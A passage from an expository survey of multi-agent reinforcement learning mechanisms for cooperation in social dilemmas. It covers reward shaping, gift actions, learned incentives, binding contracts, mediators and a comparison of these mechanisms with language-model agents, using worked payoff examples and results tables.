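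Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, got better results by learning from the group's performance. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random around a tree with 16 apples, which regrow faster when more remain. Halfway through each episode, they removed some apples. They ranked the episodes by how well the group withstood the loss, measured by a combination of total consumption, apples left, inequality and the time agents went without food. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked episodes, and trained new agents on this function plus the ordinary reward for eating.

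The new agents ate the last apple, which ends the supply for good, in 13.2% of test episodes. They also ate more in total than agents trained on the ordinary reward. In a larger world with four agents and three trees, the supply ran out in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 with the ordinary reward. These are good results on a real commons problem, but the method required a lot of input from the researchers. The best reward function was a weighted sum of six quantities they had chosen, such as the number of apples near each agent. They picked it from 27 configurations, and ranking the episodes required full knowledge of the environment and of when the disruption began.

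Several of the rejected configurations scored well on resilience because the agents hardly ate, which preserved the apples even though they are there to be eaten. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues noticed this because they also tracked consumption. Designers should log the original reward separately from the shaped one, along with at least one direct measure of the task, which takes little extra work, and should choose between methods on those measures alone.

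### Who can rewrite the rewards

Besides access to the agents' reward functions, explicit shaping requires agents that are still learning, because a new reward has no effect on a frozen policy. Most of the formulas also require each learner to receive the others' rewards during training. This takes little communication, since each D3C agent broadcasts only one number per step. The rewards must also be in comparable units, because a weight of 1/2 has a different effect on an agent that counts in dollars than on one that counts in cents.

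These conditions hold when one organisation trains all the agents together, as OpenAI did with its Dota team, or when a developer trains a policy with simulated partners. They can hold in part when the designer controls only one agent. In a two-player Stag Hunt, shaping that agent's rewards may be enough to produce cooperation, and its owner benefits too, because hunting together is the best outcome for both players. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents exploit a single shaped agent.

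When the agents belong to different owners, asking each owner to add the weight voluntarily puts the owners in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs. If both keep the weight, each earns −1. If one secretly removes it, that owner earns 0 and the other earns −3. If both remove it, each earns −2. The owners then need something that changes the real payoffs or binds them to an agreement, such as a toll, a contract or rewards that the agents send each other.

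## Adding a gift action

A designer can extend the agents' action space with a gift action, which lets each agent choose whether to give some of its reward to others. A selfish agent has no reason to give in a one-shot game, but adding the action still changes what agents learn.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

Wang and colleagues pair every original action with a gift. In the two-player Stag Hunt, an agent then has four actions: hunt, forage, hunt and give, or forage and give. Agent i's gift gᵢ is either 0 or a fixed amount G. With n agents, agent i ends the round with

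rᵢ − gᵢ + (the sum of the others' gifts)/(n − 1),

where rᵢ is its reward in the original game. The giver loses exactly what the others gain, so the total reward stays the same. Researchers call this zero-sum gifting.

Adding the gift action doesn't change the game's equilibria. Suppose agent i adds a gift while its choice between hunting and foraging and the other agents' choices stay fixed. Its original reward rᵢ doesn't change, because gifts have no effect on the original game. The gifts it receives don't change either, because everyone acts at once. Only the term −gᵢ changes, so giving lowers agent i's total reward by G whatever the others do, and no equilibrium can include a gift. Without gifts, the payoffs are the same as in the original game, so the equilibria are too.

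In a Stag Hunt, gifts can therefore only influence which existing equilibrium the agents reach, and the agents should stop giving along the way. In a run that Wang and colleagues deliberately started with frequent gifts, the agents did give less and less, and they ended up hunting together. The designer of a one-shot game can then delete the gift action after training without changing the result.

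### What learners did with the extra action

Wang and colleagues repeated their deep Q-network experiments with a gift of 10, again with 1,024 random starts per game. All the games with repeated rounds or at least three players used the medium-risk payoffs.

| Game | Better equilibrium reached without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | 56.8% | 63.3% |
| Stag Hunt, low risk | 25.4% | 22.0% |
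| Stag Hunt, medium risk | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Stag Hunt, high risk | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Repeated for 10 rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most where hunting alone carried the largest penalty, and they helped less as the number of players grew. Even in the best Stag Hunt result, almost four in five runs still ended in foraging.

At low risk the success rate fell by 3.4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so the fall may not be real. However, Wang and colleagues also saw a slight loss at low risk when they varied the size of the gift. They suggest that the larger action space makes exploration harder, and that uncertainty about the partner then makes agents more likely to choose the safe action.

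To explore, agents chose 30% of their actions at random at the start of training, and half of those included a gift. Random gifts alone therefore took an average of 0.3 × 1/2 × 10 = 1.5 points per round from each agent, more than the 1-point difference between hunting together and foraging. The partner's random gifts returned the same amount on average, but they arrived unpredictably, which made it harder for an agent to tell good actions from bad ones.

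The number of actions can also grow quickly. In a group of five, an agent with six original actions that can choose separately whether to give to each of the other four has 6 × 2⁴ = 96 combinations to explore. A single gift action that reaches everyone nearby avoids this growth, but the agent can't choose whom to reward. Alternatively, the learner can have a separate yes-or-no output for gifts, so that it doesn't have to learn a value for every combination.

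### Gifts do not lower the partner's risk

Wang and colleagues explain their results by saying that a gift reduces the partner's risk and so encourages it to hunt. In a one-shot game this can't be right, because the gift arrives whatever the partner does. An agent that hunts alone and receives a gift gets −6 + 10 = 4, but it would have got 1 + 10 = 11 by foraging. Foraging is still better by 7, as it was without the gift. A gift would offset the risk of hunting only if the partner received it for hunting but not for foraging.

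Yet gifts did enlarge the hunting equilibrium's basin of attraction in the same paper's numerical analysis, where the learners follow exact gradients and no sampling noise is involved. The learning rule itself shows why. Each agent has a score for each action and picks actions with a softmax, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Learning changes an action's score at the rate

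(the action's probability) × (its expected reward − the agent's average reward).

Let π_hunt and π_forage be the probabilities of hunting and foraging *without* a gift, and let h be the total probability of hunting, with or without one. Let A be the current advantage of hunting, which is 8q − 7 when the partner hunts with probability q. Finally, let c be the agent's expected gift cost, G times its probability of giving. Subtracting the rate for foraging from the rate for hunting shows how fast the agent's preference for ungifted hunting grows:

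A·[π_hunt·(1 − h) + π_forage·h] + c·(π_hunt − π_forage).

The first term is the ordinary effect of the payoffs. The second comes from gifts and contains only the agent's own gifts. The partner's gifts cancel because they raise the reward of every action and the average reward by the same amount.

The second term reinforces whichever ungifted action is already more likely. Gifts lower the agent's average reward, so both ungifted actions look better than average by an extra c. Softmax learning then gives more of the credit to the action the agent takes more often.

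Suppose the partner hunts half the time, so that A = −3. The agent hunts with probability 0.8 and gives half the time whichever action it picks, so π_hunt is 0.4 and π_forage is 0.1. The payoffs contribute −0.48 and the gift cost contributes 5 × 0.3 = +1.5, so the preference for ungifted hunting grows even though hunting currently loses reward. If the agent instead hunts with probability 0.2, the gift term is −1.5 and pushes it toward foraging. (Between the two actions *with* a gift, the effect is reversed, but the agent eventually abandons both.)

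The push works in both directions, but it benefits hunting overall because most starting points lead to foraging anyway, and a further push toward foraging rarely changes where they end. A push toward hunting can lead a pair to hunt when it leans that way but not strongly enough to get there unaided. The gift term also grows with G, which fits the numerical finding that larger gifts helped more.

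If this explanation is right, it doesn't matter whether another agent receives the gift. Softmax learners that destroyed 10 units of their own reward would reach the hunting equilibrium just as often as learners that gave it away.

Deep Q-networks don't follow this rule, so the derivation doesn't directly explain the table. With gifts, the three Stag Hunt success rates are nearly equal (22.0%, 21.4% and 19.0%), while without gifts they fall from 25.4% to zero. One guess is that the noise from random gifts hides the penalty for hunting alone, so more pairs settle on hunting by luck. Destroying the gifts would also test this guess. If it is right, a network's success rate should fall, because the noise comes from gifts received.

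### When agents meet again

The proof assumed that a gift can't affect what anyone else does. In repeated play it can, because an agent can give its partner a gift for cooperating in the previous round and stop giving if the partner defects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. A gift between 1 and 2 therefore leaves both better off than if the recipient had defected. If the gift comes one round late, it has to exceed 1/γ, or about 1.11 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

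The payer would still rather keep its reward, so the arrangement lasts only if the partner stops cooperating when the payments stop. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated play can create new equilibria that depend on gifts. A designer can no longer assume that the agents will stop giving gifts, or that removing the gift action after training is harmless.

The evidence on whether learners find such arrangements is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' repeated Stag Hunt, gifts raised success from 0.0% to 19.7%. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results in repeated versions of three games, with 15 runs of each and a gift of 1. Agents with zero-sum gifts soon stopped giving. They ended in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in a low-risk Stag Hunt they did not learn to hunt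 in response to the other agent's hunting. In Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither agent yields, one agent ended up exploiting the other.

The learners in that experiment were small simulated quantum circuits, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks. The set-up also worked against gifting. The agents couldn't observe gifts, so they couldn't choose their next move based on receiving one. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, a gift of 1 that arrives a round late is also too small at the experiment's discount factor of 0.9.

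Other agents in the same study cooperated in over 87% of rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma by exchanging reward tokens. But a fixed protocol determined when they sent a token and how they responded to one, so they never had to learn to give. Classified by who decides whether reward is transferred, this method is closer to explicit reward shaping than to a gift action.

### Gifts in a shared orchard

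Gifting first appeared in a much larger game. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put ten deep Q-network agents in Harvest, where apples stop regrowing in any area that the agents have picked bare. Agents could already fire a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps. The researchers added a second beam that split a gift of 1 equally among the agents it reached, and compared three ways of paying for it:

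| Gift | Who pays | Effect on total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The giver loses 1 for each gift | None |
| Fixed budget | Each agent can give away 40 per episode at no cost to itself | Each gift adds reward |
| Replenishable budget | Each agent can give away 1 for every 2 apples it collects, at no cost to itself | Each gift adds reward |

Without gifts, the agents' performance collapsed between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, when they stripped the orchard early and earned little. They recovered by learning to remove one another often enough that the remaining agents didn't exhaust the apples. Agents with either kind of budgeted gift went through an equally deep and long collapse. Only the agents with zero-sum gifts avoided it. Their performance dipped slightly and reached its final level nearly 2,000 episodes before the others', although all four groups finished at about the same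 level.

This had little to do with generosity. While exploring, the agents fired the gift beam at random and lost reward whenever someone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned to remove whoever stood in front of them partly to avoid these accidental gifts. The agents could therefore already aim the removal beam when overpicking became a problem. The two beams had the same range, which made the skill easier to learn.

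Agents with zero-sum gifts were also slower to become greedy, which is closer to what a designer would want from gifts. Lupu and Precup found this by switching off both beams and testing agents saved during training. They attribute the delay to gifts that rewarded restraint, but all the agents eventually picked greedily and almost stopped giving.

The experiment supports zero-sum gifts over budgeted ones, but a designer shouldn't expect the same benefit in an environment without a removal beam. The agents also couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't repay generous agents or refuse those that only took. Lupu and Precup cite being able to identify such cheaters as a condition for lasting reciprocity.

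Budgeted gifts carry a further risk because they add new reward to the game. A budget of 40 is worth as much as 40 apples, so agents might learn to collect gifts instead of doing the task. Lupu and Precup warn of this, although their budgeted agents did no worse than agents without gifts. Budgets also make results harder to interpret. The study's average return counts gifts received, so it could rise because of the budget rather than because agents collected more apples. Zero-sum gifts cancel out in the total, so welfare remains easy to measure.

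### Setting the size of a gift

When agents can give gifts in return for cooperation, the gift has to be larger than what the recipient loses by cooperating and smaller than what the giver gains from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means between 1 and 2. No such range exists in a one-shot Stag Hunt, because the gift can't depend on the partner's choice. Wang and colleagues found by experiment that the gift in that game must grow roughly in proportion to the penalty for hunting alone.

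A gift that works at first can become too small or too large when rewards change. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when every reward changes to k times its old value plus a constant, for instance because demand rises or a sensor wears out. The constant raises every payoff equally, so it doesn't affect the limits on the gift's size, but k multiplies both limits. If rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma become five times as large, the gift must be between 5 and 10 instead of between 1 and 2, so a gift of 1.5 is too small. If rewards shrink to a fifth, the giver loses far more by making the same gift than it gains.

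Many learning algorithms rescale returns to a standard size. Altmann and colleagues explain in a shorter version of the paper that this doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio of incentive to reward stays wrong.

The proposed remedy, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the rewards themselves. An agent whose latest result was at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the reported reward. The first agent adds the reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that keeps exploiting its partner reports 0 and gets the reply −3 − 0 = −3, so it ends up with −3 and the partner with 0. This swaps their payoffs, so cooperating is now better by 2 whatever the partner does. Multiplying all the rewards by k also multiplies the payment by k.

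Altmann and colleagues tested this with 20 runs each in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coins with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve, under four schedules of changing rewards. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating under three of the schedules. Under the fourth, cooperation dipped whenever rewards came close to zero, then recovered. A protocol with fixed tokens did about as well as DRIVE while rewards were constant, but lost cooperation in nearly every case once they changed.

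DRIVE's agents follow a protocol and can't choose whether to give away reward, so it isn't a gift action. It also relies on honest reports, and a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. A designer using an ordinary gift action can still borrow from DRIVE by setting the gift's size to a multiple of a typical difference in reward and updating it as rewards change.

### Learning what to pay

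An agent with a gift action has trouble learning that giving can benefit it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward that follows in the same episode. Giving lowers the giver's reward immediately, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many learning updates, which usually span several episodes. The giver therefore learns from the lost reward but doesn't credit the gift with the later benefit.

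Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, addressed this with a method called LIO. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate incentive function, a network that sees what the others do and decides how much to pay them. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own reward plus the payments it received.
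3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own original reward in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid.

In the fourth step, the giver works backward through the recipient's update to calculate how a slightly larger gift would have changed the recipient's policy and how that change would have affected the giver. The giver therefore has to know how the recipient learns, or estimate it from observed behaviour. Using an estimate also worked in the researchers' tests, but more slowly.

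The clearest comparison between LIO and a gift action comes from the Escape Room game. One agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but only if another pulls a lever and loses 1. The highest possible total for two agents is 9, and in 20 runs the LIO agents came close to it. Agents that could not reward each other got a negative total. Agents with a gift action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs, even though they could see what the others had chosen before deciding whether to give. In Cleanup, two LIO agents came close to the welfare of agents trained on total reward. One cleaned while the other ate apples and gave it rewards.

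LIO's payments don't come out of the payer's own reward, as Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, so they are not zero-sum gifts. The cost counts only when the incentive function is trained, and its weight was 0.0001 in Cleanup and zero in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Yang and colleagues also left out the cost when they proved that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their results in Cleanup and the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore show what agents can achieve when payments are almost free. In the Escape Room the weight was 1, but the incentive function's learning rate for the cost was only a tenth of its rate for the benefits. The weight is hard to set because too high a cost drives the payments to zero before the recipient has had time to respond.

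LIO is also sensitive to the scale of rewards. The maximum reward one agent can give another must be set by hand, and in Altmann and colleagues' tests, LIO agents kept cooperating under changing rewards only in Coins with four agents.

### Exploitation by the payer

LIO agents maximise their own reward, and they can reward a partner for cooperating without cooperating themselves. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. Welfare was about −3, better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 that two LIO agents reached.

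The partner can do worse if the payments stop. Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the door's reward in the Escape Room to 1.1, so that two ordinary selfish learners stayed where they were and got 0. With LIO, one agent learned to pay the other to pull the lever, then stopped paying, and the other kept pulling it at a loss. This is probably because an agent that almost always pulls the lever has little recent experience of staying put, so it is slow to learn that staying put would now be better.

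Chelărescu then gave the agents an action for rejecting payments. This ended both the exploitation and the cooperation, and the agents went back to staying where they were. That result may depend heavily on the game's rewards. Pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1 and the door gives a reward of 1.1, so only a payment between 1 and 1.1 benefits both agents. In the original game, the reward is 10, so a much wider range of payments would benefit both agents. That game would be a better test of whether rejection destroys cooperation.

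The giver can lose as well. In Chelărescu's Cleanup run, the agent collecting apples gave away so much reward that it ended with −60, while the cleaner got 100. Two ordinary learners got about 5 each. Whenever the giver tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning. A designer should therefore track the group's welfare and also compare each agent's reward after gifts with what it gets when no agent can give.

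Kong and colleagues' method, LASE, is designed to prevent exploitation by tying an agent's gifts to how much its partner helps it. Each agent estimates how much more it gained from its partner's action than it would have from the action it expected. It gives the partner a share of its own reward proportional to that difference, or nothing if the action was no better than expected. In Cleanup, a LASE agent gave more to a scripted partner that always cleaned than to one that only collected apples.

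In another test, a single LASE agent joined three ordinary selfish learners, and one of them learned to clean in return for gifts. An agent trained on the group's total reward raised welfare by a similar amount in the same position, but it did all the cleaning itself and got nothing. Gifts therefore have an advantage over a weight on the others' rewards when a designer controls only one agent. As with DRIVE, though, a formula in the training code decides when a LASE agent gives, and an owner who wants to receive gifts without giving any can switch it off.

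## Adding contracts and mediators

An agent with a gift action can stop giving at any time, so its partner can't count on the reward. With a binding contract, the agents agree in advance on who will pay whom and under what conditions, and the environment makes the payments automatically. A mediator chooses the moves of every agent that delegates to it, so it needs no payments. Both contracts and mediators can get selfish agents to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which gifts cannot do.

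### How agents make a contract

The method comes from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), which Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) extended in a journal article with nearly the same title. Before the original game begins, the agents go through a short negotiation:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a set that the designer has defined.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it.
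3. If all accept, the contract changes the agents' rewards for the rest of play. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

A contract is a formula that sets payments between agents based on the current state and the agents' actions. The payments sum to zero, so a contract can raise welfare only by changing what the agents do.

The proposer gains one action for each contract in the set, and the other agents gain the actions "accept" and "reject". The moves of the original game stay the same, but the state must also record which contract is in force, because the best move depends on it. Each agent therefore has to learn how to behave under every contract it might sign.

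The set of possible contracts can be very large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a general contract needs four numbers, one for each combination of moves. With eight agents and five actions each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations in every state, and the contract needs seven numbers for each. In practice, a designer picks a narrow family of contracts, such as a fine for one harmful action, and lets the agents choose the amount.

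### A fine of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the contract makes any defector pay 1.5 to the other agent. If both defect, the two fines cancel out.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. With a fine of f, an agent facing a cooperator gets −1 from cooperating and −f from defecting. Against a defector it gets −3 + f from cooperating and −2 from defecting. The advantage of cooperating is f − 1 in both cases, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant.

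Selfish agents would sign this contract because each expects −1 with it and −2 without it, when both would defect. Neither agent pays the fine if both cooperate, so the fine has no upper limit in theory, whereas a gift in return for cooperation had to be between 1 and 2. But a very large fine makes rewards noisier while the agents are still defecting by accident.

Contracts can also remove the bad equilibrium in a coordination game. In the Stag Hunt with a penalty of −6 for hunting alone, suppose a contract makes each forager pay its partner a fine f. Against a forager, hunting then earns −6 + f, while foraging still earns 1 because the two foragers' fines cancel. If f is above 7, hunting is dominant and foraging together is no longer an equilibrium.

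### Why every equilibrium becomes optimal

Haupt and colleagues prove that all *subgame-perfect* equilibria maximise welfare when agents can sign contracts. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the agents' policies also form an equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points they never reach. This excludes equilibria that rest on threats an agent wouldn't carry out. The theorem requires that the agents observe the full state, the set of contracts is rich enough, and no agent can escape a contract it has signed.

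The core argument is easiest to follow with one proposer and one responder. Let W be the highest possible welfare and v be what the responder would get in the original game after rejecting a contract.

1. The responder can always reject, so it gets at least v in any equilibrium.
2. The proposer can offer a contract with a ruinous fine for any departure from the behaviour that produces W, plus a payment that leaves the responder with slightly more than v. The responder accepts, both agents behave as the contract requires, and the proposer gets just under W − v.
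3. The proposer must therefore get at least W − v in any equilibrium, or it would offer that contract instead. Together the agents get at least W, which is also the most they can get.

The second step uses each condition. The set has to include such a contract, and the contract has to be able to detect a departure and penalize the agent that departs.

The argument also shows that the proposer takes almost the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, W and v are both −2, so the proposer ends up with almost 0, while the responder signs for barely more than the −2 it would get under mutual defection. One such contract combines the fine of 1.5 with a payment of just under 1 from the responder to the proposer. A designer who wants a fairer result can restrict proposals to symmetric contracts, such as the plain fine, under which each agent gets −1.

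With several responders, each has to vote as if its own vote were decisive. If they vote simultaneously and each expects someone else to reject, none gains by accepting, so a good contract can fail. Voting one after another avoids this. Allowing more than one agent to propose can make the guarantee fail, as an example in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* shows.

Haupt and colleagues have a weaker result for agents that see only part of the state, which is that richer sets of contracts lead to higher welfare. But agents take longer to explore a richer set, so the designer's choice of contracts is mainly a trade-off between how good the best contract is and how easily the agents can find it.

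### Can gifts change the equilibria after all?

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* argues for contracts partly by claiming that gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. The proposition it cites, from Wang and colleagues, covers only one-shot games, so it does not support the claim for the longer games in which the paper tests its method.

Gifts can create a cooperative equilibrium in a repeated game that has none without them. Suppose that in each round agent B can work, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises agent A's by 2. A has no moves of its own, so B never works, however often the two meet. Now suppose A can give B a gift of 1.5 in any round. If A gives as long as B has always worked, B works as long as A has always given, and both stop for good after any lapse, each earns 0.5 per round. A would earn 2 once and nothing afterwards by withholding a gift,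 and B would earn 1.5 once by taking a gift without working. With a discount factor γ, continuing is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is at least 2 when γ is 3/4 or more. Cooperation is then an equilibrium with a welfare of 1 per round, whereas the only equilibrium without gifts has a welfare of 0.

However, never working and never giving is still an equilibrium, and learners may well end up there. The sound argument for contracts is that they can eliminate the bad equilibria, whereas gifts in repeated play can only add good ones.

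### Learning to sign

The theorem applies to agents that already know what each contract is worth. Learning agents have to find this out, and a contract may look worthless at first. Two agents that act at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma average −1.5 with or without the contract, because the payments cancel out. Two agents that have already learned to defect get −2 either way. Signing increases the agents' rewards only once they have learned to cooperate under the contract, and they can't learn that until they have signed it often enough.

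Learning to use contracts is harder in larger groups. If each responder accepts at random half the time, a proposal passes with probability 1/2 in a group of two, 1/8 in a group of four and 1/128 in a group of eight, so new learners in the largest group would rarely experience a contract.

Haupt and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), which splits training into two phases. In the first, the training program imposes contracts on the agents, who learn how to play under each one. In the second, the agents keep those policies and learn which contracts to propose and accept. By then, signing a good contract raises an agent's reward immediately. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a single policy takes the current mixture of goals as an input and learns to pursue many such mixtures.

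*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* compares MOCA with plain contracting, gifting, separate training on each agent's own reward and joint training for the whole group. The experiments cover five domains, from single-move games to simulations of traffic, pollution management and a shared resource, with groups of two, four and eight agents. Plain contracting struggled because of the exploration problem, which MOCA reduced.

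The agents in these experiments had less to discover than the theorem might suggest because, as Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm learns only the size of the payment. The researchers set the condition for payment beforehand, so they must already know which behaviour to discourage. A designer who knows this and controls all the rewards could impose the payment as a fine, which is easier for agents to learn from. Contracts are worth the extra training when the agents have different owners, who must consent to any change in the agents' rewards.

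In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) automate part of the designer's work of choosing contract terms. Their method searches over possible contracts, treats feasibility as a goal alongside performance, and chooses each new trial by how much it should reveal about the best trade-offs. In social dilemmas, it found feasible contracts that improved coordination and total reward. Someone still has to define the space of contracts that the method searches.

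### Mediators

Ivanov and colleagues add an action, "commit", that lets an agent hand its choice of move to a mediator. The mediator sees which agents have committed and then chooses their moves, while the others choose their own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit and defects for an agent that commits alone. With the usual payoffs, this gives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner commits |
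|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1, −1 | −3, 0 | −3, 0 |
| Defect | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| Commit | 0, −3 | −2, −2 | −1, −1 |

Committing is never worse than defecting and is better by 1 if the partner also commits. Unlike an agent that cooperates on its own, an agent that commits can't be exploited. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, because committing gains nothing against a partner that always defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a coordination problem, but a much safer one than the Stag Hunt, since an agent loses nothing if it commits and its partner doesn't.

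The agents must know, or be able to learn, what the mediator will do. Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator and the agents together, and the mediator's reward was the sum of the committed agents' rewards. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, both agents committed about 96% of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate about 98% of the time when both had committed and about 1% of the time when only one had.

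#### Free-riding on a mediator

A mediator that only maximises its members' rewards can fail in larger groups. Ivanov and colleagues show this with a public goods game in which each of three agents can contribute one unit. The game doubles the contributions and divides the total equally among all three, whether or not they contributed.

If two agents commit and the mediator contributes for both, each member gains 1/3 and the outsider gains 4/3. If the outsider joined, everyone would gain 1, so it stays out. Neither member has a reason to leave, because the mediator would then stop contributing for the other. The group settles on two contributors instead of three.

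The remedy is for the mediator to contribute with lower probability when an agent has not joined. If it contributes for each of two members with probability 3/4, the outsider's expected gain falls to 1, the same as it would get by joining. Each member's expected gain also falls, to 1/4, but only while the third agent stays out.

Ivanov and colleagues trained such a mediator with two constraints. An agent that commits should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by committing. Training gives a constraint more weight when it is violated. With two of three agents committed, the constrained mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.77, close to the calculated 0.75.

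The next table shows average reward in the one-shot game, scaled so that 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone does.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises members' reward | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The constraints had a moderate effect with three agents and accounted for nearly all of the difference with ten or more. A designer who tests a mediator only on pairs of agents will miss the problem, because a two-player game has no outsider who can profit from two members' cooperation.

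Longer commitments also help. In a repeated version with three agents, the unconstrained mediator reached 0.15 when agents could leave after every step and 0.96 when they had to commit for ten steps at a time. The constrained mediator improved from 0.48 to 0.99. With long commitments, joining only has to benefit an agent on average over the ten steps, but an agent that joins a bad mediator is stuck with it for longer.

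In all of these games, the best joint behaviour is obvious and the only difficulty is getting agents to agree to it. Ivanov and colleagues chose them for that reason and leave harder environments to later work. The mediator also has access during training to every agent's observations and rewards, including those of agents that haven't committed.

#### What a mediator cannot do

Ivanov and colleagues cite a proof by Monderer and Tennenholtz that every symmetric game (one in which all agents have the same choices and payoffs) has a mediator that maximises welfare and that all agents are willing to use. An asymmetric game may have no such mediator. In the earlier example where B works for A's benefit, B gets −1 if the mediator makes it work and 0 if it stays out. The mediator has no way to pay B, so B will never commit. A contract solves this game because A can agree to pay B between 1 and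 2 for working.

Contracts are therefore the natural choice when the best outcome requires some agents to do unpleasant work for others. Mediators suit cases where everyone gains from the same joint plan, or where agents can't transfer reward to each other.

### Language models that negotiate their own terms

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repetition and reputation, using language models as the agents. Earlier experiments had mostly tested one mechanism at a time. The six models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each was told to maximise its own points.

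The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2.
- **Public goods:** three agents decide whether to contribute one unit each, and the game multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally.
- **Traveler's Dilemma:** two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both get the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 and the other loses 2, so each wants to undercut slightly.
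- **Trust Game:** one agent decides whether to invest more with a second, who simultaneously decides whether to share the returns.

To choose a contract or mediator, each model proposed a design and then voted for every design it approved of. The design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract set one payment for each action, which an agent taking that action would receive from the others or pay to them. The winning contract took effect only if every agent then signed it. A mediator specified which action to play for each possible number of agents that delegated to it.

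Joint signing matters in theory. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that players cannot achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each commits to payments on its own.

In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and the models saw the last three rounds. The models kept the same partners under repetition, while under reputation they met new partners each round and saw what those partners had done before. A fuller version of reputation also showed them the records of those partners' own past partners.

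In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The single-game figures are rescaled from the average points Tewolde and colleagues report.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
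| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Contracts did best overall, mainly because of their large lead in the public goods game. They matched mediators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and plain repetition did better than either in the Trust Game. A designer with only two agents that meet often may therefore gain little from a contract system.

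More information about past behaviour made reputation less effective. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models don't handle long records well. In the games with reputation, the models also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs.

#### Where proposals went wrong

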